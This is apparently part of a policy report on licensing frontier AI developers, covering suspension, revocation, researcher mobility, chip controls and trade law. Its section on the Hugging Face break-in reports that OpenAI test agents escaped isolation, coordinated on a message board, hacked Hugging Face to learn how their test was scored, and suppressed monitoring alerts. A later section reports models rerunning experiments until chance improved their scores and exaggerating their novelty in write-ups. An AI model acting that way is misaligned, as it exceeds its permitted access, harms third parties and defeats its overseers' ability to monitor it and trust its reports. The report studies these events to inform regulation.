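Revocation is much harder to reverse than suspension. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave up its right to audit public companies in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice. The US Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 2005, but by then nearly all of the firm's 28,000 American employees had left. A frontier developer's researchers would probably leave faster. That is a good reason to suspend a licence first and revoke it only after a full hearing.

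### Notice, emergency orders and appeal

Under section 2.202 of the NRC's regulations, an order must describe the alleged violation or hazard, and the licence holder normally has 20 days to answer and ask for a hearing. If safety requires it or the violation was wilful, the order can take effect at once. The holder can then challenge the immediate effect by arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". Even if the hearing officer agrees, the order stays in force until the commissioners have considered the matter.

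Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority cannot collect a fine from a contractor or suspend its contract until the contractor has had a reasonable opportunity to exhaust its remedies in court. Emergency orders to prevent serious harm to the marine environment are exempt. If an AI agreement adopted this rule without a similar exception, a developer could train another generation of models while it challenged its suspension in court.

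ARI's blueprint puts the burden of going to court on the government. Only senior officials in named offices could issue an emergency order, which could halt development or internal use, or recall a model already on sale. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, but only for a fixed period. To extend the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and either side could appeal.

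Seventy-two hours is long enough to pause an experiment but rarely long enough to find out what went wrong, so judges would have to accept fairly rough evidence at first. The need to show imminent harm is a bigger limitation, because it would make the power hard to use once an accident had ended, even if the developer had not fixed the cause. A licence condition could fill that gap, because the authority would only have to show that the developer no longer met it.

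Short licences do not avoid any of this in the United States, because if a holder applies for renewal on time, federal law generally keeps the old licence in force until the agency has decided.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

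OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Faults in the test made some of the tasks impossible. Agents with those tasks looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents ended up using an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files and divided up the work. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

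The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the intruders reached five customer datasets.

METR has good evidence of what the agents did. Its small team spent six days at OpenAI reading a large set of internal records, although it had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable to get through them. OpenAI could redact confidential information, but METR says it knows of no important redaction that the report doesn't mention. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's repairs or its own inquiry, so it provides little evidence on whether managers were negligent.

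California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during experiments, broke its own policies, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about how closely it supervised such experiments and withholding information from investigators. The court has not yet ruled on any of these allegations.

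*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. If other laboratories do have the same problem, a licensing authority would have a reason to check their test environments as well as OpenAI's.

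### Which step would have been proportionate

On the facts it accepts, OpenAI would probably have breached a developer licence's conditions that it keep control of its models and monitor them well enough to notice when it had lost control. California's allegations, if true, would add false statements and obstruction of an inquiry to the breaches.

It is less clear whether OpenAI's incident reporting would justify suspending or revoking a licence. OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's summary of the complaint. A licence would normally require reports to the authority, not to the public, so a developer that had reported every incident in confidence and on time would have met the requirement.

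The proportionate response in July would have been an immediate restriction barring OpenAI from testing hacking ability in models without their usual safeguards until outside engineers had confirmed that the agents could not get out. There was no need to switch off ChatGPT because, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release.

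Suspending frontier training would have been reasonable by October. According to Boone, OpenAI said early that month it had discovered that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Restricting one kind of test is not enough if the developer cannot rely on its monitoring anywhere. OpenAI had already promised in August to slow model development while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Under a formal suspension, the authority, rather than OpenAI, would have decided when the overhaul was good enough.

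Revocation would have been excessive on the evidence published so far. It would become reasonable if a court found that OpenAI had lied about its safeguards, or if the company defied an order to let inspectors in.

California had no licence to restrict, but it did have promises from OpenAI. When the company restructured in October 2025, California Attorney General Bonta's office negotiated concessions, including that safety would be a priority, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). A year later, about four months after the attack, Bonta had to ask a judge to make the company change its practices.

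The suit also seeks any profits from the alleged violations and up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its business. The size of this penalty is hard to predict because it depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both defendants, the maximum total would be $400,000. But Californian courts sometimes count each misled customer as a separate violation, and a million customers would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant.

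Punishment can also discourage openness. METR admits that it worried about deterring other developers from inviting outsiders in after an accident, and that this influenced how it edited the report. Compulsory inspections would partly solve this problem. The authority should also punish concealing an accident more heavily than the accident itself, since it will often rely on the developer to report it.

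### Powers to block releases

Much of the debate in the United States has been about blocking the release of models, which would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. In September 2026 senators were drafting a bill to let the government block models it judged unsafe from being released. Stan (2026) explains in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would cover only the most advanced models and that companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, fellow Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not published the bill's text or settled how much power the government should have.

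The talks had stopped by the end of the month. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying a committee could not take up the bill until the session after the November election.

Other proposals followed, with different tests for when officials may act:

- A House bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
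- Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers a draft in October that would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) objected that it let companies decide how many deaths were acceptable.
- Three members of the House published an outline for a broad safety law on 19 November, announced in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

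California also published recommendations that week. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* counted three proposals from California and Congress that week, none of them law, and criticised them for assuming that somebody will recognise an imminent catastrophe in time. The break-in supports that criticism, since OpenAI did not notice a large attack by its own agents. It is also unclear whether the break-in would have met a test of imminent catastrophe. The Iowa Attorney General and others in a coalition of states said OpenAI's conduct posed an imminent risk of substantial harm, but the known damage was modest.

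The executive branch has acted before Congress. ARI writes that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", which would go beyond the June restriction on Anthropic's Mythos-class models. ARI is campaigning for a law to replace this practice, and its claim is hard to check because so much happens in private.

If ARI is right, the United States already has something like a power to suspend, but without a formal procedure. A company cannot show that it meets a standard the government has not disclosed to it, and it may not want to sue a government that is also its customer. Other countries cannot tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because they wanted to use it first. A treaty should require governments to publish their reasons for every block, with secret details removed.

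### When the home authority will not act

A national authority may hesitate to suspend the company that its government is counting on to lead the world in AI. The parties could let other countries overrule the authority, as the EU does in data protection. Ireland regulates many American technology companies in Europe, and in December 2020 it proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. Regulators in other EU countries objected, and in 2021 a European board made Ireland raise the fine, which ended up at €225 million.

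Banking goes further, because the European Central Bank can withdraw the licence of any bank in the euro area after consulting the national regulator. Both systems depend on courts that every member already obeys, and a treaty between the United States and China would have no such courts.

Countries can also act separately. A second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. On 11 March, China ordered its airlines to stop flying the model, and Europe's regulator grounded it on 12 March. The American regulator, which had certified the plane, did not ground it until 13 March. The other regulators did not need its permission because each was protecting its own passengers and airspace.

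A dangerous model that stays inside its developer's data centre never enters another country's territory, so other governments cannot stop it from operating the way they can ground an aircraft. They could only put pressure on the developer or its government by refusing the company's other products or withholding chips and computing power.

A reasonable procedure would let any party present evidence to the developer's home authority and ask it to act within, say, ten days. If the authority refused, an international panel would decide, and the home country would have no vote. Meanwhile, other parties could restrict the developer within their own borders, perhaps for three months, the limit that EU data protection law sets for urgent national measures. If the panel ordered a suspension and the home country ignored it, the other parties could treat the developer as unlicensed.

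Rival governments would be tempted to abuse the power to demand a suspension. China or the United States might demand the suspension of a developer in the other country just before an important release. Requiring a large majority of the panel and penalising accusers whose evidence proved worthless would help. But a superpower could still leave the agreement rather than enforce a suspension against its best company, and the panel could not prevent it from leaving.

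### What revocation leaves behind

When a licence is revoked, the developer still has its model weights, code, chips and staff, and its customers still rely on its models. If its duties ended with its licence, a company that had proved unable to keep a dangerous model secure would no longer be required to do so.

Under nuclear law, an owner that permanently shuts a reactor and removes the fuel may no longer run the plant. Its licence remains in force until the site is clean, which can take up to 60 years. A former AI developer should similarly keep a custody licence that requires it to protect the weights, admit inspectors, keep records and report thefts, but does not allow it to train anything new.

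As in a bankruptcy, the weights could later go to a licensed buyer, or the authority could order their deletion. The US Federal Trade Commission set a small precedent for deletion in 2021, when it made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. Nobody can prove that a company has destroyed every copy, though. A cloud partner may also have one, so an order would need to name every organisation with access.

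Customers need a different solution, such as the one used in banking. California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March 2023 and put the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in charge. By Monday a temporary bank had opened with all the deposits, and another bank bought most of the business later that month. Most customers could carry on almost as normal, while the shareholders lost their investment.

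An AI authority could likewise appoint an administrator to keep existing, tested models running for six months or a year while customers moved elsewhere. It should do this only if the models themselves were safe to use. The administrator would need engineers who knew the system, and many of them would be looking for other jobs. Large American banks must write plans for how they would fail in an orderly way. A similar plan for an AI developer could name the people needed to run and guard its models, and set aside money to pay them to stay.

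If a hospital or power company could not manage without a developer's model, that dependence would be a strong argument against revoking the developer's licence, and might protect the developer from revocation. The authority could reduce this risk by requiring critical services to have a tested alternative. Investors might also demand compensation for a lost licence, depending on investment law.

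### Chips that need a current licence

A developer could ignore a revocation and keep training, particularly if its government protected it. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose guarding against this by putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks what the chip is doing. This processor could block any computation above a set size unless the user had a current licence. It could also block the chip if the owner did not install an update about every three months.

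If licences expired automatically, an authority could stop a developer by not renewing its licence. If the licence covered only large computations, the developer might still be able to use the same chips to serve customers.

Three months between updates is too long, however. A developer that lost its licence the day after an update could finish a very large training run before its chips stopped. In three months, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed perform about 3×10^26 operations, three times California's threshold for a frontier model. Petrie and colleagues would make the interval adjustable. With weekly updates, the same chips could perform only about 2.4×10^25 operations before they stopped.

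The design would let anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states control the rules. No government would want a single rival to be able to switch off its data centres, so a treaty would need to give control to a group. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complicated the rules can be. The safeguard would not cover ordinary chips already in use, so for several years the authority would still depend on data centres to cut off a developer that had lost its licence.

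## Whether the rules follow researchers who move

A licence binds an organisation, but its researchers can leave. Even if an authority suspends a developer, blocks its chips or deletes its weights, the researchers still know how to build its models and can join a rival or start a company. An agreement could license only their next employer, or it could also put duties on the researchers. Governments have tried several ways of controlling people with sensitive knowledge, with mixed results.

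### What leaves with a researcher

When a researcher leaves, the weights, code, data and computing power stay with the developer, and taking copies of secret files is usually a crime. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer who had copied files about the company's AI technology while setting up a business in China.

Researchers can lawfully take their general skill with them, including a feel for when a training run is going wrong. Knowledge of which experiments succeeded may be a trade secret, but a court can hardly stop someone from remembering it.

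That knowledge is valuable because most experiments fail. Suppose a developer spends $4 billion on experiments and $1 billion on the final training run. A former employee who remembers what worked might let a new company skip three-quarters of the experiments and build a similar model for $2 billion instead of $5 billion. The new company would still have to raise the $2 billion. The knowledge also goes out of date. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, someone who left two years ago has missed a ninefold improvement, except for what other researchers have published.

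### Laboratories founded by former staff

Former OpenAI staff have founded at least three well-funded laboratories. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, co-founded Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab.

| Laboratory | Early funding | First models |
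|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, founded in 2021 | $704 million by April 2022 | Released Claude in March 2023 |
| Safe Superintelligence, founded in June 2024 | $3 billion by April 2025 | Had released none by the end of 2025 |
| Thinking Machines Lab, launched in February 2025 | $2 billion by July 2025 | Had released none of its own by the end of 2025, but sold a tool for adjusting other developers' open models |

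Claude came out on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-4, which was the stronger model. Anthropic did not catch up with GPT-4 until March 2024, about three years after it was founded, and by then it had raised billions of dollars more. xAI's founding team came largely from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other leading laboratories. The company reached the frontier in February 2025, less than two years after its founding, but by then it had raised about $12 billion.

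An experienced team with several billion dollars can therefore reach the frontier in two or three years, though many teams do not. Inflection and Adept also had founders from leading laboratories, and both gave up competing at the frontier within three years.

Investors now provide the money sooner. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, co-founded Discovery Loop, which has raised $1.2 billion in its first funding round, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises US$1.2 billion* (2026). Dina's *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (2026) reported that Emulate, founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, was in talks to raise up to $700 million.

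Researchers also often move between established developers. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks employment data, estimated in 2025 that about eight engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way. It put two-year staff retention at 80% for Anthropic and 67% for OpenAI. If a leading developer loses a third of its recruits within two years, its rivals will learn many of its methods anyway. An authority that tried to approve every move would spend most of its time doing so.

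### Researchers who change countries

Few of the top Chinese researchers working in the United States seem to have gone home. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, began with a sample of 675 researchers who had papers accepted in 2019 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

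The ten who went to China had a large effect for their number. Two founded companies, two took leading jobs at technology giants and five became professors. One founder, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, among the best models with downloadable weights. An agreement cannot rely on a low rate of departure, because one person in a hundred can start a serious developer.

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, to trace the careers of the 223 researchers credited on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's first five papers. They found affiliations for 201 of them. Of these, 111 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions and only 49 had ever had an American affiliation, 31 of them for just one year.

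The Hoover Institution updated the study in June 2026, by which time DeepSeek had published seven papers with 356 authors. The share with purely Chinese careers was almost unchanged, at 53.5% (145 of 271). Of the authors who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3% had ended up in China.

These figures are consistent with those of Sheehan and Zhuang. People who write papers for a Chinese company are bound to be mostly in China, so the DeepSeek data cannot show what share of American-trained researchers returns to China. The data therefore do not support Zegart and Johnston's conclusion that the United States fails to keep the researchers it trains.

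OpenAlex may also have confused some authors with other people of the same name. The study's list of current affiliations includes a children's hospital in Boston. The study also counts DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among those who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although published profiles describe a career spent in China. If such errors are common, the true share of DeepSeek's researchers with American experience is probably lower than 24%.

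That would strengthen the study's main finding that China can train frontier researchers at home. Even if the United States had stopped every Chinese researcher from leaving, DeepSeek would still have had most of its team.

### Licences for individuals

Nuclear and aviation regulators license people as well as companies. An American reactor operator must pass a written examination and an operating test. The licence is for a particular plant, lasts up to six years and ends when the operator leaves the company. A pilot, by contrast, can keep the same licence when moving to another airline and can often have it recognised in another country.

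Pilots and reactor operators need licences, but people who only study aircraft or reactors don't. An AI authority could similarly license the few people at each developer who can start a frontier training run, give others access to the weights or turn off monitoring. A pilot's licence, which stays valid when the pilot changes employers, seems the better model for skills that apply anywhere, such as how to respond when an AI agent escapes a test. Access to one developer's systems should end on the day a person leaves, so it suits a licence tied to a particular facility, like a reactor operator's.

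Licensing every AI researcher would be much harder. Examiners can test whether a pilot can land with a failed engine because the industry agrees on how a pilot should do it. There is no comparable agreement on how to train a superhuman model safely, so an exam might test little more than whether researchers know the paperwork.

Records of serious misconduct could follow researchers to new jobs even if individual researchers were not licensed. Before British banks fill certain jobs, they must ask the candidate's employers of the past six years about any misconduct. AI developers could have to ask an applicant's past employers whether the applicant had ever disabled monitoring or hidden an incident. The applicant would need the right to see and challenge the answer, because a former employer might use it to take revenge on a whistleblower.

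Another option is a waiting period between jobs. Google DeepMind has reportedly made some staff in Britain wait up to a year, on full pay, before joining a rival. AI changes so quickly that a lot of what a researcher knows would be out of date by then. But the same rule would delay a researcher who wanted to move to a more careful developer. California, where many of the leading developers are based, also generally refuses to enforce noncompete agreements.

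### Controls based on citizenship

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring "US persons" to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. The term includes American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, so an American engineer already working in Shanghai could need a US licence to continue in the same job.

Because of the rule, American equipment makers withdrew staff from Chinese factories within days, and the Dutch company ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 Americans in senior positions at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, all of whom had to consider whether they could stay.

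It is less clear how much the rule slowed China's chip industry. Huawei launched a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip less than a year later. The United States also restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022, so the effect of losing American engineers is hard to separate from the effect of losing American machines. People can also change citizenship. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, was American when the rule began, but by 2025 the company's annual report listed him as Chinese.

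American "deemed export" rules control what foreign staff may learn. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, the law treats this as an export to China, so the employer may need a licence first. Permanent residents and published research are exempt. The rule gives companies a reason to limit access to secrets, but there is little public evidence on how many leaks it prevents. Two people doing the same job may also have different access because of their nationality, which is hard to reconcile with a treaty whose members are supposed to trust each other's licensed developers.

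A treaty could use citizenship more fairly. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to make it a crime for its nationals to help make chemical weapons anywhere in the world. An AI agreement could require members to forbid their nationals from knowingly directing unlicensed frontier training, including in countries that haven't joined. Researchers could still live where they liked and work on almost anything. The rule would be difficult to enforce against someone who never came home, but many would not want to risk being unable to visit their families.

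### Travel limits in China

China has gone furthest in controlling AI researchers directly. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that important staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. By September the government had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Meta's purchase of Manus had added to officials' fears of losing technology and talent.

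China's new investment rules took effect on 1 July. Where China prohibits the export of a technology, the rules also restrict sending technical staff abroad or giving technical guidance across borders, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* explains. Without these restrictions, a company barred from exporting a technology could still transfer it by sending the staff who designed it abroad.

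Since 15 September the Chinese government has also been able to ban citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules or endanger "industrial or technological security". It can bar people who engage in illegal activities abroad from leaving again for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), warns that officials can define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

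It is too early to measure the effects, but the rules may drive away some of the people they are meant to keep. Because the travel limits apply to people who have already become important, an ambitious student has a reason to leave early and not come back, as Bloomberg also suggested.

Travel limits are also hard to justify under human rights law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China has signed but not ratified, protects everyone's freedom to leave any country. Governments may restrict this freedom where necessary for national security, but the UN committee that interprets the covenant said in 1999 that a state may not keep people from leaving merely because they know state secrets. An AI agreement that required or encouraged exit bans would conflict with this principle and give repressive governments an excuse to stop critics from leaving.

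### Paying scientists to stay

When the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its weapons scientists went months without pay, and Western governments feared they would sell their skills to countries such as Iran and North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, and a similar centre opened in Kyiv. The two centres paid tens of thousands of scientists and engineers, many of them former weapons experts, to do civilian research.

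The best evidence on whether Western grants worked is a survey of 602 Russian scientists that Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria, and scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. But the survey measured intentions, and people who win foreign grants may differ from those who do not.

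The programmes also wasted some money. American government auditors examined a related Energy Department scheme in 2007 and found that more than half of the scientists in the projects they reviewed had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. The grants did not stop everyone, either. In 2011 the IAEA reported strong indications that a foreign expert, widely identified in the press as a former Soviet weapons scientist, had helped Iran with explosives between about 1996 and 2002.

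Grants would do little to stop AI researchers from joining a rival today. The Soviet scientists were poor, whereas technology companies reportedly offered a few AI researchers more than $100 million each in 2025. Grants would make much more sense under a halt, because many researchers would be out of work. Paying 5,000 people $500,000 a year each to work on safety or medicine would cost $2.5 billion a year, about twice what Discovery Loop raised in one round.

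A halt would also restrict researchers more than licensing would. Scher and colleagues want to ban research that advances towards superintelligence, even when it involves no large training run, because better algorithms would let people build dangerous models with fewer chips. They would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Inspectors would have to question scientists about their ideas, and a researcher could not always know beforehand whether an experiment would produce a forbidden result. A licensing system can avoid most of these problems by controlling large training runs and leaving ordinary research alone.

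### When a new laboratory should come under the rules

If an agreement mostly doesn't regulate individuals, regulators need to know when those individuals start a new developer. The spending test proposed by Ball and Ramakrishnan could identify the new developer too late. A start-up that raised $1.2 billion and spent it evenly over two years would spend $600 million a year, well below their example threshold of $1 billion. Yet $600 million would pay for about four training runs of 10^26 FLOP at the prices used earlier.

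A rule that applied to every company founded by former staff of a licensed developer would take effect early enough, but it would mostly cover companies that build products on other people's models and will never train a frontier model. It would also penalise people for leaving, even those who left over safety, as several of Anthropic's founders partly did.

It seems better to tie registration to a company's funding and computing power than to its founders' careers. The rules could require a company to register within 30 days of raising $100 million to train general-purpose models, or ordering enough computing power for 10^25 FLOP in a year. It would name its senior researchers and describe its plans, but would not need a licence until it was about to exceed the licensing threshold.

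Anthropic would have had to register after its first funding round, of $124 million in May 2021. The authority would have had 22 months to learn about the company before Anthropic released Claude. Safe Superintelligence would have had to register about three months after it was founded, when it raised $1 billion. A founder wealthy enough to need no outside investors could avoid the funding test, but would still have to order chips.

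### If AI systems do the research

Rules about researchers matter less if developers no longer need many researchers. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports in *Import AI 455* (2026) that the vast majority of people he meets at frontier laboratories now write code entirely through AI systems. But writing code is only part of AI research. Epoch AI has divided that research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current systems automate each one.

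In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which tested whether AI agents could do a whole research project. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time, without internet access, to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. The researchers compared the results with a method that people had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

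GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous assessment, but only 15% after the researchers allowed for its slower training. It seems to have relied on methods it already knew. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both exaggerated in their write-ups how new their methods were. A person would have had to check all their work.

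Newer models, which had probably seen the human paper in training, did better but still did not match its results. If knowing the idea is not enough for an AI system, it may not be enough for a rival company either, which may need to hire away researchers who can make the idea work.

The test covered only one invention, and the answer could change quickly. The case studies in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also suggest that agents do best where success is easy to verify. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

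Even without full automation, a few people can now do the work of a large team. At Mirendil, founded mainly by former Google DeepMind and Anthropic staff, one researcher directed AI agents that wrote more than 99% of the code for a new coding model. The project took three and a half months and used less than $10 million of computing, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026). In the company's own comparison of five models, the new model came second at predicting code. Discovery Loop says it has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops with a founding team of 43, according to EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026).

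At the prices used earlier, $10 million would buy at most 7×10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25. Mirendil's model was not a frontier model, but the project shows that counting departing staff may reveal little. An authority that investigates only when a quarter of a developer's researchers leave could miss the one person whose judgement mattered most. At Mirendil, the researcher still chose which ideas to pursue and which results to trust, decisions that the agents in Epoch AI's test made badly.

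Automation could still make it easier to regulate organisations. If a developer keeps its best research agents to itself, more of its ability to build models stays with it when researchers leave, but if it sells access, those researchers can rent the same agents. The authority could therefore require licensed developers to check who is renting research agents in large numbers, just as data centres would check large buyers of computing power.

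## Whether licensing is compatible with trade and investment law

Governments that joined a licensing agreement would still be bound by the trade and investment treaties they had already signed. Trade treaties let a government complain when another shuts out its companies, while investment treaties let a foreign company claim damages from a government directly. No tribunal is known to have ruled on an AI licence, so the best guide is past disputes over gambling, shrimp, cigarettes and mobile phones.

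### When a foreign model counts as a service

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) binds every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO), including the United States and China. It covers services that a company sells across a border or through a local office. If a Brazilian bank pays to use a model running in a Californian data centre, the developer is supplying a cross-border service.

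GATS dates from 1994, but WTO judges have applied it to later technology. In 2009 they held that China's commitments on distributing sound recordings covered music sold over the internet. Trager and colleagues concede that whether trade law covers AI is debatable, but they assume it does, partly because of that precedent. A government might argue that its commitments on software and data processing were never meant to include a model that can plan a cyberattack. The United States lost with a similar argument in a dispute over online gambling, where it claimed that its commitment on "other recreational services" did not include betting.

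Published weights are harder to classify, because WTO members have never agreed whether a program delivered online is a good or a service. Weights stored in an imported robot would come under the rules for goods. A model that a developer uses only in its own laboratory is not traded.

Much of what a developer licence controls, such as who may start a training run, has little to do with trade law. Problems arise when a country blocks a foreign model or applies different rules to a foreign-owned developer.

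### Quotas, equal treatment and fair procedure

According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, few GATS duties apply to every service. The most important is to treat all WTO members alike. The duties on market access and national treatment apply only in sectors where a country has made specific commitments. Many countries have made such commitments for computer services.

| GATS article | What it requires | A licence rule that could breach it |
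|---|---|---|
| II, most-favoured-nation treatment | Treat suppliers from all WTO members alike | Only developers from countries in the agreement may apply |
| XVI, market access | No caps on the number of suppliers or on foreign ownership | The authority will grant only five licences |
| XVII, national treatment | Treat foreign suppliers at least as well as domestic ones | Foreign developers must pass extra tests |
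| VI, domestic regulation | Run licensing impartially, decide in reasonable time and allow a review | The authority leaves an application unanswered |

In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body held that a ban on supplying a service is a quota of zero. Antigua and Barbuda had complained in 2003 about American laws against online betting, and the United States had replied that its laws set no numerical limit.

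Some trade lawyers think this was a mistake, because it treats an ordinary rule about how companies may provide a service as a limit on how many may provide it. The difference matters because a country can justify a breach of its market access commitments only under a short list of exceptions. A licence that any qualified developer can get seems much closer to ordinary regulation, while a ban on all foreign frontier models would look much like the American betting laws.

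A competent authority should have little trouble complying with Article VI. WTO Plurilaterals' *Services Domestic Regulation* describes an initiative in which 70 WTO members agreed on more detailed rules for licensing services, such as a requirement to use objective and transparent criteria. The rules do not include a test of whether each licensing requirement is necessary, so other governments could not use them to argue that a safety case is too much work.

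### Demands for source code

Some newer trade agreements restrict what inspectors may ask to see. Article 19.16 of Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, also known as the USMCA, says a member may not demand source code from another member's companies as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using their software. A regulator may still require the code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination if it guards against unauthorised disclosure.

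The consumer group Public Citizen objects that regulators may be unable to justify an investigation until they have seen the code, and its *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) also warns that the article limits independent audits. The first objection seems too pessimistic for licensing, since checking one developer's application is surely a specific examination. The second is more serious, because the exception covers only code that a company gives to the regulatory body. An agreement that relied on private assessors, as the FRONTIER Act would, might have to let the regulator obtain the code and share it with them under its supervision.

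The article may not protect model weights. It covers source code and any "algorithm expressed in that source code", and the agreement defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps. Weights are only numbers, so they do not seem to fit that definition. The article's list of conditions also omits developing software, so it might not cover a licence to train a model even if it covers a licence to sell one. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* lists a side letter on source code and model weights among the possible results of the agreement's current review.

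Another USMCA article bars members from requiring foreign companies to use local computing facilities as a condition of doing business. An American licensing authority so could not easily require a Canadian developer to run its models in American data centres, where inspectors could reach them.

The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that includes Britain but neither the United States nor China, has a narrower ban and a weaker exception. Global Affairs Canada's *How to read the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP)* explains that the CPTPP kept the text of an earlier agreement, the TPP, except for some suspended provisions. Article 14.17, which contains the ban, was not suspended. IP-Watch's *TPP Article 14.17 Free Software No Harm No Foul* (2015) shows that the article protects only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure.

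A chatbot with millions of subscribers is probably mass-market software, while a model built to run a power grid is not. Unlike the American article, the CPTPP article has no exception for regulators, although it lets a government require changes to code that breaks its laws. An authority that wanted to read a chatbot's code might therefore have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions.

### Exceptions for safety

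The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) lets a country break its commitments when necessary to protect human life or health, public morals or public order. According to Trager and colleagues, WTO judges consider how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much the measure restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available. They expect trade limits based on international AI standards to pass this test, provided the limits reduce risk.

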